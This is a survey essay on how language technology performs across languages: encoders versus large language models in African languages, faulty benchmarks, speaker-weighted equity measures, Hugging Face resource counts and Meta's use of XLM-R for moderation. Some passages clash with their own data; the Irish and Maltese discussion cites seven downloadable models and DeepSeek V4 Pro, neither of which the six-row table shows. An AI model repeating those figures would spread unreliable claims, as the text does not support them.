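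Results for text-only encoders are more encouraging for languages with some data. In Conneau and colleagues' tests, the large version of XLM-R scored 7.4 points higher than the base version on Swahili entailment and 3.3 points higher on English. This narrowed the gap between the two languages from 19.3 points to 15.2, even though both versions were trained on the same 1.6 GiB of Swahili text.

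## Comparisons with large language models

Most people now use language technology through chatbots, which run on large language models trained to write text. These models are far bigger than any encoder and have learned from much more text. The best have nearly closed the gap with English on multiple-choice tests, at least in Swahili and Yoruba. Cheaper models still do much worse in these languages than in English, and even good models do much worse in languages with less text, especially when they have to write.

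Researchers usually test these models by zero-shot prompting or by few-shot prompting, which adds some worked examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights.

### Four languages of southern Nigeria

*Ibom NLP* (Kalejaiye, Beyene and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders and large language models on the same sentences in Anaang, Efik, Ibibio and Oro. These languages are spoken mainly in Akwa Ibom State, and their numbers of speakers range from about 3.7 million for Ibibio to 400,000 for Oro. Google Translate, FLORES-200 and SIB-200 covered none of them. Linguists who speak the languages translated FLORES-200 sentences, and the researchers copied the SIB-200 topic labels onto the translations.

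The encoders were fine-tuned on 701 labelled sentences, and the large language models were prompted with 0 to 20 labelled examples. The table gives accuracy on 204 test sentences per language. The published encoder averages leave out Anaang, so the ones here are recalculated over all four languages.

| System | English | Anaang | Efik | Ibibio | Oro | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
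| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 91.8 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 54.9 | 46.1 | 55.9 |
| AfroXLMR-61L, fine-tuned | 90.4 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 89.2 | 60.8 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no examples | 87.8 | 70.1 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 51.0 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20 examples | 88.7 | 73.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 65.2 | 74.8 |

AfroXLMR-61L, an encoder adapted to 61 African languages, beat every model prompted without examples. It led Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 0.6 points, or about five of the 816 test sentences, so the two were effectively tied. When prompted with 20 examples, Gemini was clearly ahead on average.

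The gap was much larger in Oro than the averages suggest. AfroXLMR-61L, the encoder, led Gemini by 15.5 points there when Gemini had no examples. Oro has the fewest speakers and is the most distant from the other three languages. The encoder had no Oro text in pretraining either, but it had the 701 labelled sentences. With twenty examples in the prompt, Gemini roughly matched the encoder.

On average, every system scored lower in these languages than in English, and the smallest gap was 13.9 points, for Gemini with 20 examples. GPT-4.1 scored below even XLM-R, and giving it five examples did not help. All the prompted models date from 2025, and none of the studies that compare the two kinds of model on the same test sentences includes the newest models.

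### Fourteen African languages and the others

*AfroBench* (Ojo and colleagues, 2025) combines 22 datasets covering 15 tasks in 64 African languages. A smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, has seven tasks in 14 of the languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used its scores in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* to help decide which languages are ready for AI safety testing. The table shows two of the models they compared, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download.

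| Task | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African average | Gemma 3 27B, English | Gemma 3 27B, African average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a user's intent | 87.8 | 84.4 | 79.6 | 55.2 |
| Topic classification | 89.7 | 84.8 | 87.3 | 74.2 |
| Entailment | 88.5 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 51.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 93.4 | 62.4 |
| Knowledge questions | 71.4 | 60.2 | 74.2 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 87.6 | 47.5 |
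| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 | 68.9 | 33.1 |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 | 79.5 | 52.6 |

Gemma and GPT-4.1 are about equally good in English, but the average gap between English and African languages is 26.9 points for Gemma and 14.0 for GPT-4.1. English scores are therefore a poor guide to performance in African languages. GPT-4.1 was nearly as good in African languages as in English at classifying short texts, but 21 points worse at entailment. Entailment had the smallest transfer gap for encoders in well-resourced languages, so the ranking of tasks by difficulty has changed as well as the size of the gap.

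These 14 languages are among Africa's better-resourced ones. Azime and colleagues also present regional scores on SIB-200 and Belebele, which cover many more languages. The table compares Africa with western, northern and southern Europe.

| Model | Topics, Africa | Topics, Europe | Reading, Africa | Reading, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.9 | 85.1 | 60.6 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.6 | 87.5 | 70.2 | 92.6 |
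| GPT-4o | 74.9 | 88.2 | 77.0 | 87.2 |

All three models had their lowest regional average in Africa, but performance there has still improved. The large XLM-R, fine-tuned on English labels, averaged 41.4% on SIB-200 in the Atlantic-Congo languages, while GPT-4o averaged 74.9% in African languages with no fine-tuning on the task. The two averages cover different sets of languages, and the African one includes easier cases such as Afrikaans, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 30 points.

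The amount of text available in a language still matters. Across the 14 languages, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's score relative to English and the size of the language's FineWeb2 corpus was 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation. Azime and colleagues warn that 14 languages is a small sample.

They sorted the languages into four classes and called 15 of them fully ready, 10 mostly ready and 33 emerging. These labels are easy to misread because they also reflect the number of speakers and whether a country has a national AI policy. Yoruba, for example, is "fully ready" despite weak translation scores. Nearly all of Africa's more than 2,000 languages fall into the fourth class, "foundational support needed", which contains every African language missing from FLORES-200 except Nigerian Pidgin.

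### What the laboratories publish

The companies' own scores are more recent and much higher. Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* gives its current Claude models' results on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions in 42 languages. The table shows each model's scores in four of these languages as a percentage of its English score.

| Claude model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
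|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

All four models score lowest in Yoruba among the 14 non-English languages listed. Fable 5.2, the strongest, reaches 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba, while Haiku 5.5, the smallest, reaches 87%. If a model made 10 errors in every 100 English questions, it would make about 11 in Yoruba at 98.5% of its English score and almost 22 at 87%. A Yoruba speaker can now get nearly the same accuracy as an English speaker, but only from an expensive model. The scores also come from the highest reasoning setting, which costs the most to run.

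The improvement has been fast. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives results on school science questions translated for OpenAI into five African languages. GPT-4 scored 89.7% in English, 83.5% in Swahili and 31.7% in Yoruba, which is not far above guessing. GPT-4o, the newer model, scored 94.8%, 86.5% and 65.8%. Its Yoruba score was 69% of its English score. Two years later, the figure for Fable 5.2 was 98.5%, though on a different and probably harder test.

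These results cover few languages. MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, a trade magazine article, names the languages in which OpenAI tested its 2025 model, which are the same 14 that Anthropic lists. Swahili and Yoruba are the only ones from sub-Saharan Africa. The list includes no Indigenous languages of the Americas, such as Quechua, and also omits Wolof, Amharic, Tigrinya and Uyghur. OpenAI had tested Amharic, Hausa and Northern Sotho in 2024. Google says that Gemini supports over 400 languages but, according to Kalejaiye and colleagues, has not disclosed which ones. Anthropic says that Claude keeps "meaningful capabilities" in languages with fewer digital resources, but gives no figures for any outside its list.

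### How much of the gap comes from faulty tests

Some of the measured gap does not come from the models. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili but only 80.0% in French, which makes little sense for a language with so much text.

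There were two kinds of fault:

- Some translations changed the problem. In one, "every second glass costs only 60% of the price" became "each additional glass" in German. In another, a question about girls who are not in the scouts lost its "not".
- The scoring program misread correct answers. It treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it read "2.000", one way of writing two thousand in French, as 2. It also failed to recognise Bengali numerals, which cut Gemma 3 27B's Bengali score to 45.2%.

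Peter and colleagues fixed the scoring program and corrected the problems, including 22 of the English ones. The table shows how many points each model lost relative to English before and after these changes, calculated from their scores.

| Model | French, before | French, after | Swahili, before | Swahili, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
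| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 | −0.4 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 4.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 13.2 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 18.4 |

The correction removed almost the whole French gap for every model. It also reduced the Swahili gap for the three strongest models to at most 1.2 points, or three problems out of 250. But the smaller models, which people can run on their own computers, kept most of their Swahili gap. Gemma 3 12B's fell only from 13.2 points to 12.0. Faulty tests therefore explain the strange results in well-resourced languages much better than they explain the weakness of small models in Swahili.

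The correction method probably makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is. When most of the strong models failed a translated problem, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again and checked whether models could now solve it. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the English original. If models failed a sound translation because their Swahili was weak, it would also have been revised until they could solve it. Peter and colleagues also point out that strong models now solve nearly every MGSM problem, so a harder test might still reveal large gaps. The problems have also been public since 2022, so some may have been in the models' training data.

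The AfroBench-Lite scores show signs of similar trouble. Llama 4 solved 97.6% of the English mathematics problems but scored 25.0% on English reading comprehension, the same as guessing, and 11.2% on English knowledge questions, well below guessing. The most likely explanation is that the scoring process misread its answers. GPT-4.1's English reading score of 73.9 is also suspiciously low beside Gemma's 93.4. Scoring errors like these can make the gap between English and other languages look larger, but they can also make it look smaller if they lower the English score more than the others.

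Translation errors could explain part of the gap between Oro and English, but not why one system beats another on the same Oro sentences, since both receive the same text. Azime and colleagues think known faults in the Yoruba part of FLORES-200 lowered the Yoruba translation scores.

### Adding African text to open models

Language adaptation works on large language models much as it does on encoders. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining several open models on about 26 billion tokens. Most of this was text in 20 African languages, and the rest included code, mathematics, and English documents that GPT-4.1 had translated into 17 of those languages. The table gives average scores over seven tasks for Qwen 3 14B, a model from China with 14 billion weights.

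| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 58.7 | 73.0 |
| Hausa | 32.2 | 66.1 |
| Amharic | 42.0 | 64.7 |
| Oromo | 35.4 | 62.0 |
| Yoruba | 33.7 | 61.2 |

The adapted model averaged 63.6 across all 20 languages, compared with 60.7 for Gemma 3 27B, which is almost twice its size. The adapted model's English score fell from 83.4 to 79.9 but remained well above its 20-language average.

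Training a model on more text in a language does not improve all of its abilities. When Yu and colleagues adapted Gemma 3 12B using only ordinary text, its translation score rose by 13 points, but its scores on mathematics and knowledge questions fell slightly. Adding code, mathematics and translated documents raised the mathematics score from 23.8 to 30.9. Web text in small languages covers few subjects, which the researchers think is why adaptation often fails to improve reasoning.

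The gains barely reached languages that were not in the new text. Yu and colleagues adapted a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 4B, to the 20 languages and tested it on five others, Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, where its average score was 32.0, compared with 32.3 before adaptation. When they added 30 more languages to the training text, including these five, the average for those five rose to 48.6, and scores in the original 20 languages did not change. This comparison is cleaner than those of seen and unseen languages for XLM-R, because the languages and tests stayed the same and mainly the training text changed. It suggests that large language models need text in a language for much the same reason that encoders do.

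### Understanding a language and writing it

Topic classification, entailment and multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands a text. The model answers with a label or a letter, so it can score well without being able to write a correct sentence in the language. Encoders cannot generate text, so these are the only tasks on which they can be compared directly with large language models.

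Adapting Gemma 3 12B with new text greatly improved its translation but not its reading. Its reading comprehension score in the 20 African languages went from 68.8 to 68.7, while its translation score rose from 44.1 to 65.0. Translation requires both reading and writing, but since the model's reading hardly changed, most of the gain probably came from better writing.

In the four Nigerian languages, Kalejaiye and colleagues scored translations with chrF++, which measures how many short strings of letters and words a translation shares with a human one:

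chrF = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

P and R are precision and recall, as in F1, but counted over these strings, and the formula gives more weight to R. Given no examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 31.0 out of 100 translating into English and 23.3 translating from English, though it had identified the topic of two thirds of the sentences.

The automatic scores were also unreliable. Bilingual speakers rated 50 translations into English per language, from Gemini with ten examples and from M2M-100, a translation model with only 418 million weights. The researchers had fine-tuned M2M-100 on 331,000 religious sentence pairs in Efik and English, then on 1,000 general ones in each language. The two systems had similar average chrF++ scores (29.0 for Gemini and 30.3 for M2M-100), but people rated M2M-100 far higher in Efik (71.3 against 51.1) and Anaang (31.0 against 9.4), and somewhat lower in Ibibio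 (9.8 against 16.8). The Oro raters disagreed too much for their scores to be usable. Both systems' ratings were very low except in Efik.

In a simpler test, Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in many African languages and used software to check whether it replied in the same language. It usually did in Swahili, but in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara it often refused or replied in English. They treat this as a measure of understanding, but a model could understand a question in Tigrinya and still answer in English. The software may also have mislabelled some replies, since language classifiers are least reliable for small languages.

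*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests models on about 7,500 questions about pictures of local life, which native speakers wrote in 15 African languages, with English versions. Models did much worse when they had to write the answer than when they could choose it from four options. Some of the smaller open models got almost no written answers right when the question was in an African language. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well in the African languages as in English, but its score dropped sharply in both without the options, so part of the difficulty is knowing the answer rather than writing it.

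### When an encoder is still the better choice

Chatbots and translation require a model that can generate text. The choice of model for sorting, tagging and search depends on how many texts the developer has to process, how many labeled examples they have, and where the software must run.

Gemini scored best in the Nigerian languages when its prompts included 20 labelled sentences. Unless it can reuse earlier computation, the model must process 21 sentences to classify one, whereas a fine-tuned encoder processes only that one. An encoder also gives a probability for every label in a single pass. A generative model produces its answer one token at a time, and a reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens before it answers. These differences could determine whether a newspaper can afford to sort a million old articles.

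Model size matters to anyone who wants to keep data on their own computers, such as a clinic with patients' messages. At two bytes per weight, the large XLM-R takes up about 1.1 gigabytes and the adapted Qwen 3 14B about 28. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would reduce Qwen to 7 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop but not on most phones. Users cannot run the strongest commercial models on their own computers because the owners do not release the weights. A developer who needs a small model that runs offline has to choose between an encoder and the kind of generative model that still has a large gap in Swahili.

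The main drawback of an encoder is that it needs labelled data. Kalejaiye and colleagues used 701 labelled sentences per language to match Gemini's results with none, so prompting is the easier way to start on a topic classifier in Efik or Ibibio. An encoder is a better choice for Oro, or for a task such as dependency parsing, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below every fine-tuned encoder in tests on nine African treebanks.

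## Surveys of which languages and speakers are served

Surveys of the whole field count how many languages have any working technology and how many people speak them, whereas a test score measures how well one model handles one language. Surveys consistently find that working technology covers a small share of the world's languages, but that a much larger share of its people speak those languages. It is harder to say which language should be developed next, because that depends on how much weight speaker numbers get and what score an untested language receives.

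### Weighing languages by their speakers

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a measure that later surveys have adopted. It starts with the utility of a technology in a language:

u = score in the language / best possible score

Where nobody knows the best possible score, utility is a language's score divided by the best score in any language. For translation, the best score was 70, between Serbian and Croatian. These languages are very similar and few other pairs could come near that score, so utilities for translation look low.

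The second part is demand, the weight that each language gets:

d = n^τ / Σ n^τ

Here n is the number of speakers, the sum runs over all languages, and τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1. At τ = 1 every speaker counts equally, so Hindi gets far more weight than Breton. At τ = 0 every language counts equally. The overall measure, M, adds up demand times utility:

M = Σ d × u

M is 0 if the technology helps nobody and 1 if it works perfectly in every language.

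Suppose there are only three languages, with 100, 10 and 1 million speakers, and a technology's utility in them is 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. If speakers count equally, the average utility M is (100 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2) / 111 = 0.96. If languages count equally, M is (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.60. The technology therefore looks much closer to finished when speakers count equally.

The choice of τ also changes which language to improve first. The table shows how much M would rise if developers perfected the technology in one language and left the others unchanged.

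| Speakers | Utility now | Rise in M at τ = 1 | Rise in M at τ = 0.4 | Rise in M at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 million | 0.6 | 0.036 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| 1 million | 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.081 | 0.267 |

The middle language ranks first at τ = 1 and the smallest ranks first at τ = 0. Their order flips at a τ of about 0.30, where 10^τ × 0.4 = 0.8. The right value of τ is a moral question and can't be derived from the formula.

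The formula also leaves out how much work it takes to improve service in each language. The table assumes that developers could reach perfect utility in either language, although the smallest has much further to go and probably much less text. If a year's work added 0.1 to the utility of either one, the middle language would come first at every τ above 0.

### Which languages come first

Blasi and colleagues applied the measure to published results on six tasks. Speech synthesis covered the most languages, more than 630, or about a tenth of the world's languages, but for most of them the quality was about half that of the best English system. Entailment and question answering had test data in only 15 and 17 languages, respectively. Translation out of English covered 101 languages and scored 0.25 when all speakers were counted equally, but about 0.005 when all languages were.

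Their priorities shift in the same way as in the invented example. If every speaker counts equally, the languages to improve first are Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and others that technology already serves fairly well. Balancing speakers and languages favours Amharic, Bambara, Bengali, Yoruba, Kurdish and Oromo, which have many speakers and poor technology. Weighting languages more equally puts small Indigenous languages first, such as Warlpiri in Australia and Itelmen in Russia.

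*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) is a public leaderboard that uses this measure. Named entity recognition scored 0.449 when each speaker counted equally and 0.0067 when each language did. The difference comes almost entirely from coverage. The systems covered 60 of the 6,671 languages listed, or about 0.9%, but these are the mother tongues of 59% of the world's people. Dividing each score by its coverage gives an average utility of about 0.75 either way. By this measure, the systems worked about as well in the smaller languages they covered as in the larger ones, and the language-weighted score is low because thousands of languages have no system or no test.

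The leaderboard ranks under-served languages at τ = 0.4. For question answering, the top three were Portuguese, Japanese and Urdu. Portuguese and Japanese, which few people would call neglected, ranked this high because the leaderboard had no question-answering results for them and assigns untested languages a utility of zero. The ranking is therefore a better guide to where test results are missing than to where speakers have the worst technology.

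Utility scores can also overstate how useful a model is. A model that guesses among the three entailment labels is useless, but gets a utility of about 0.33. XLM-R, which averaged 38.5% on entailment in ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, would have a utility of about 0.39. Blasi and colleagues point out the problem with guessing and warn that the link between a test score and what a user gains may be complex.

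### Wealth, speakers and research

Blasi and colleagues searched an archive of more than 60,000 papers on language technology for the names of languages. They screened out names that are also ordinary words, such as Even, She and Label. They then tested whether the number of speakers or the size of the speakers' economy better predicted how many papers mention a language.

Economic size was a better predictor. The table compares models by how well they predicted languages they were not fitted on, using a logarithmic scale on which the best model scores 0.

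| What the model used | Prediction score |
|---|---|
| Economic size | 0 |
| Number of speakers | −69.8 |
| Neither | −437.1 |

The gap between the first two is more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But speaker numbers alone gave 84% of the improvement that economic size did, so they also matter.

The two predictors, number of speakers and economic size, also overlap by construction. Blasi and colleagues assigned each language a share of its country's GDP in proportion to its speakers. Nahuatl has 1.7 million speakers, about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so it gets 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. A language's economic size is therefore its number of speakers multiplied by the country's average income. They found that research on a language increases with its number of speakers, and increases further if those speakers live in a rich country. This cannot show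 the effect of poverty within a country, because the measure assigns Nahuatl speakers Mexico's average income.

Academic rewards do little to encourage work on more languages. Blasi and colleagues ranked each paper's citations against those of papers from the same year and venue, and found that the number of languages in a paper did not predict its rank. A researcher who tests a method in ten languages instead of one therefore does more work but can expect no more citations. Their analysis allowed the effect to vary between research areas, so covering more languages may still bring more citations in some areas.

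Languages with larger economies also tend to have more text. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, found a correlation of 0.56 between the size of a language's economy, calculated in a similar way, and the number of articles in its Wikipedia. Google's engineers chose mBERT's languages by the size of their Wikipedias, so the model's language coverage probably reflects some of the inequality between economies.

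Ranathunga and de Silva also checked which languages mBERT and XLM-R cover. Of 217 languages that have many speakers and an established role in institutions such as schools and government, the two encoders together include 88, or 41%. Of the 129 they leave out, 51% are African. Among the smaller or less established languages that the encoders include, 75% are European, the rest are Asian, and none are African.

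### Counting models and datasets

The largest recent survey, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026), counts the models and datasets listed on Hugging Face for each of 6,003 languages, including extinct ones. It uses archived copies of the site from every December from 2020 to 2025, and it covers speech technology as well as text because many languages are mainly oral.

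They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. With the n languages arranged from the lowest total y₁ to the highest yₙ, it is

G = (n + 1 − 2 × Σ (n + 1 − i) × y_i / Σ y_i) / n

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 if every language has the same total and approaches 1 if one language has everything. It is 0.30 for the three invented languages, whose utilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The calculation does not include speaker numbers.

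The coefficient for resources on Hugging Face was 0.910, and it rose to 0.966 when Occhini and colleagues counted only models and datasets in a single language. A multilingual model adds one to the total of every language it lists, and some list hundreds, so including these models makes the languages with the fewest resources look better supplied than they are.

Occhini and colleagues also ranked languages by their number of models and fitted a curve in which the count falls as a power of the rank:

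x(k) = C / k^α

Here x(k) is the number of models for the language at rank k. The best fit had two parts. Down to about rank 116, held by Maithili, α was 0.89, so doubling the rank divides the number of models by about 1.9. Below that, α was 1.69, and doubling the rank divides the number by about 3.2. Nearly all the languages above the break are official languages of countries or international bodies. Occhini and colleagues interpret the break as the point where institutional support ends, which is reasonable, though the curve itself contains no information about institutions.

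Their strongest claim is that the gap is widening exponentially. English gained up to 50,000 models in one year, while languages near the bottom, such as Kwangali in Namibia and Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained about four a year on average. The absolute gap has clearly grown, but it would also grow if every language's total doubled each year. A language with 10 models and one with 10,000 would then have 20 and 20,000, and the Gini coefficient would stay the same. Yearly Gini coefficients would be better evidence of whether the distribution is becoming less equal.

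Datasets are also concentrated in English, though the trend is unclear. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the volume of data on Hugging Face, while English speakers make up 18.5% of the world's population. Spanish accounts for 0.2% of the data and 6.8% of the population. Chinese accounts for 1.0% and 14.3%, though Chinese developers also publish on their own platforms. English-only datasets account for 79.4% of all downloads to date but 67.6% of those in November 2025. Multilingual datasets that include English account for 11.8% of all downloads and 20.1% of that month's. This suggests developers are using more multilingual data, though one month is weak evidence.

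Occhini and colleagues also compared the spread of chatbots with that of mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars. They added up the speakers of every language that at least one of eight chatbots covered and fitted an S-shaped growth curve. The older technologies spread slowly at first, but chatbot coverage grew fast from the start and then levelled off, partly because one release can add dozens of languages at once. The count also includes languages no matter how badly the chatbot handles them, and it counts multilingual people more than once.

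### Speaker numbers explain little

The number of models for a language only loosely follows its number of speakers, which suggests that developers don't build models where the most people need them. Occhini and colleagues compared the logarithms of both numbers across 1,732 languages with at least one model. Speaker numbers explained about 30% of the variation, and a language with ten times as many speakers had, on average, only about twice as many models. Leaving out the 20 most-spoken languages, including English and Mandarin, barely changed the result.

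| Language | Speakers | Models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | about 85 million | 10 |
| Wu Chinese | about 80 million | 10 |
| Chittagonian | about 13 million | 1 |
| Igbo | about 31 million | same as Breton |
| Breton | about 200,000 | same as Igbo |

Finnish and several Saami languages of northern Europe also have many more models than their speaker numbers predict, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages. Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English are also well covered, probably because scholars value them and their texts are free of copyright. A country's wealth does not guarantee that models cover its languages. In Nigeria, 14.7% of languages have at least one model, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia.

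The 30% figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.55, close to the 0.56 that Ranathunga and de Silva found between economic size and Wikipedia articles. Occhini and colleagues call their correlation weak, while Ranathunga and de Silva call theirs moderate. The two studies measure different outcomes, so they cannot settle whether wealth or speaker numbers matter more. Blasi and colleagues provide better evidence because they compare the two factors directly.

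Some accounts of the mismatch overstate it. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) scored 7,613 languages on strength in daily life and presence online. They put about 2,000 languages (27%) in a group that is strong offline and nearly absent online, and describe these languages as having millions of speakers. But a language needed only an above-median strength score to qualify, and the median language is small. Ranathunga and de Silva count only 364 languages in the largest size class of the reference work Ethnologue, which starts at a million users. The group includes some very large languages, but most of its members must be much smaller.

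### An index of readiness

Occhini and colleagues' second contribution is EQUATE, an index meant to show where developers could most easily build language technology. It combines 29 features in three groups:

- resources for AI, such as web text, Bible translations, dictionaries and existing models
- digital infrastructure, such as phones, home internet and connection speeds
- social and economic conditions, such as schooling, income and the language's official status

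The weights come from two surveys, in which 28 specialists in multilingual technology ranked the first group of features and 20 specialists in technology adoption ranked the other two. The multilingual technology specialists ranked the amount of text in Common Crawl highest. Only one respondent in each survey worked at an African institution.

The index multiplies the three group scores and takes the cube root:

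readiness = (G₁ × G₂ × G₃)^(1/3)

A language that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 in the three groups gets 0.40, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.57, so high scores in two groups cannot fully make up for a low score in the third. The index then lowers the result if the language lacks certain yes-or-no features, such as a Bible translation.

More than a thousand languages beyond the well-served ones had the foundations for language technology, but 597 of them, mostly in Africa and Asia, had fewer than three models or other tools. CHIA (2026), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, described these 597 as having "solid data foundations". The study makes a weaker claim, since for some languages the foundation is an archive of recordings, a local preservation project or a grammar book, which developers cannot use to train a model such as XLM-R.

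The index depends heavily on the location assigned to each language. Schooling figures come from the region or country around a language's central point, so an Indigenous language of California gets California's score regardless of its speakers' schooling. Where a country has no figures, the index uses those of a country at a similar level of development. Counts of web text also depend on automatic language identification, which mislabeled most of the text classified as Moroccan Arabic in FineWeb2.

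Occhini and colleagues say that readiness describes what is feasible and does not show that a community wants the technology. They recommend asking speakers directly.

### What a listed language gets

A model on Hugging Face shows that someone worked on a language, but not that the model is any good, as Occhini and colleagues point out. They searched conference papers for test datasets and found that, when they ranked languages by number of models, the chance that a language had one fell below 50% at rank 196. Hundreds of languages therefore have a model but no published test in the field's main archive. The search was deliberately cautious and will have missed some tests, but a language without one could be badly served without anyone outside its community noticing.

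Missing tests also distort measures of inequality. In *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022) tested XLM-R and MuRIL on English and the 22 languages that India's constitution recognises. Fine-tuning on Hindi instead of English improved the speaker-weighted scores, but the Gini coefficient stayed at about 0.76. They concluded that the models had raised average performance without reducing inequality.

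Most of that 0.76 comes from the shortage of tests. Only 3 of the 23 languages had entailment data, and the other 20 counted as zero. Even if the model did equally well in all three, the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 3/23 = 0.87, and the published value is 0.87 or 0.88. For question answering, with 4 languages tested, the same calculation gives 0.83, which is the published value. No improvement to a model could bring the coefficient below these values. Khanuja and colleagues recognise that most of the languages have no test data and call for more, but readers can learn very little about the models from their Gini figures.

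Counts of models can also understate how well a language is served. Nigerian Pidgin has only 10 models for its 85 million speakers, but it is close enough to English that encoders tagged it well in the African treebank tests.

More commonly, a model officially covers a language but handles it badly. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine large language models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. In one game, a model describes a word without using certain related words, and a second copy of the model tries to guess it. The score, out of 100, combines how often the models followed the rules with how well they played.

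| Model | English | Irish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 50.6 | 16.9 | 34.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.6 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 21.4 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

Irish and Maltese have the institutional backing that Occhini and colleagues associate with the top of the distribution. Yet all seven models that anyone can download did far worse in Irish than in English, and all but DeepSeek V4 Pro did far worse in Maltese. The two commercial models had a much smaller drop in Irish, and GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English. Faulty translations of the games could explain some of the losses, since native speakers checked only six languages, not including Irish or Maltese. But in every language at least one model completed 86% of its games, so the material was usable. OpenAI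 and Anthropic models translated and checked the games, which might have given those companies' newer models a small advantage.

Users of less-resourced languages also pay more. Across all nine models, the median non-English language cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower.

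## Evidence from systems in use

Companies have built multilingual models into everyday products, but they publish much less about how those products perform than researchers publish about benchmarks. Content moderation on social media is the best-documented case. Meta has described using XLM-R to find hate speech, and speakers of four low-resource languages have reported that harmful posts stayed up and harmless ones disappeared, but outsiders can rarely trace a mistake to a specific model. Studies of AI use by country give firmer numbers, though the effect they attribute to language is small and uncertain.

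### XLM-R as a moderator

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says on its transparency site that it trains XLM-R in one language and uses it in others "without additional training data", a method called zero-shot transfer. It does this because people post in more than 160 languages on its services, and one model is easier to run than 160. But XLM-R's pretraining covered only 100 languages, so it had no pretraining in at least 60 of the languages in use. The page dates from January 2022, and Meta may have replaced the model since.

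Meta's published results look excellent. In November 2020, Meta reported that its software had found 94.7% of the hate speech it removed from Facebook before any user reported it, up from 24% in 2017. It gave part of the credit to XLM, the predecessor of XLM-R. Three months later its chief technology officer, Schroepfer (2021), in *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection*, put the figure at 97%. The measure is

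proactive rate = removed posts that software found first / all removed posts

The proactive rate leaves out posts that nobody removed. If users write 1,000 hateful posts in some language, and the company removes 97 that its software found and three that users reported, the rate is 97%, although 900 posts are still up. A language in which the software finds almost nothing produces few removals, so it barely affects the company-wide rate. Schroepfer credited the rise in removals that quarter, from 22.1 million to 26.9 million, largely to better detection in widely spoken languages such as Spanish and Arabic, and gave no figures for any single language.

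Meta's critics point out that its published hate speech figure is easily overstated. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm involving AI, Mark Zuckerberg told a congressional hearing in 2021 that Meta used AI to identify over 95% of hate speech content. The published figure does not support that claim.

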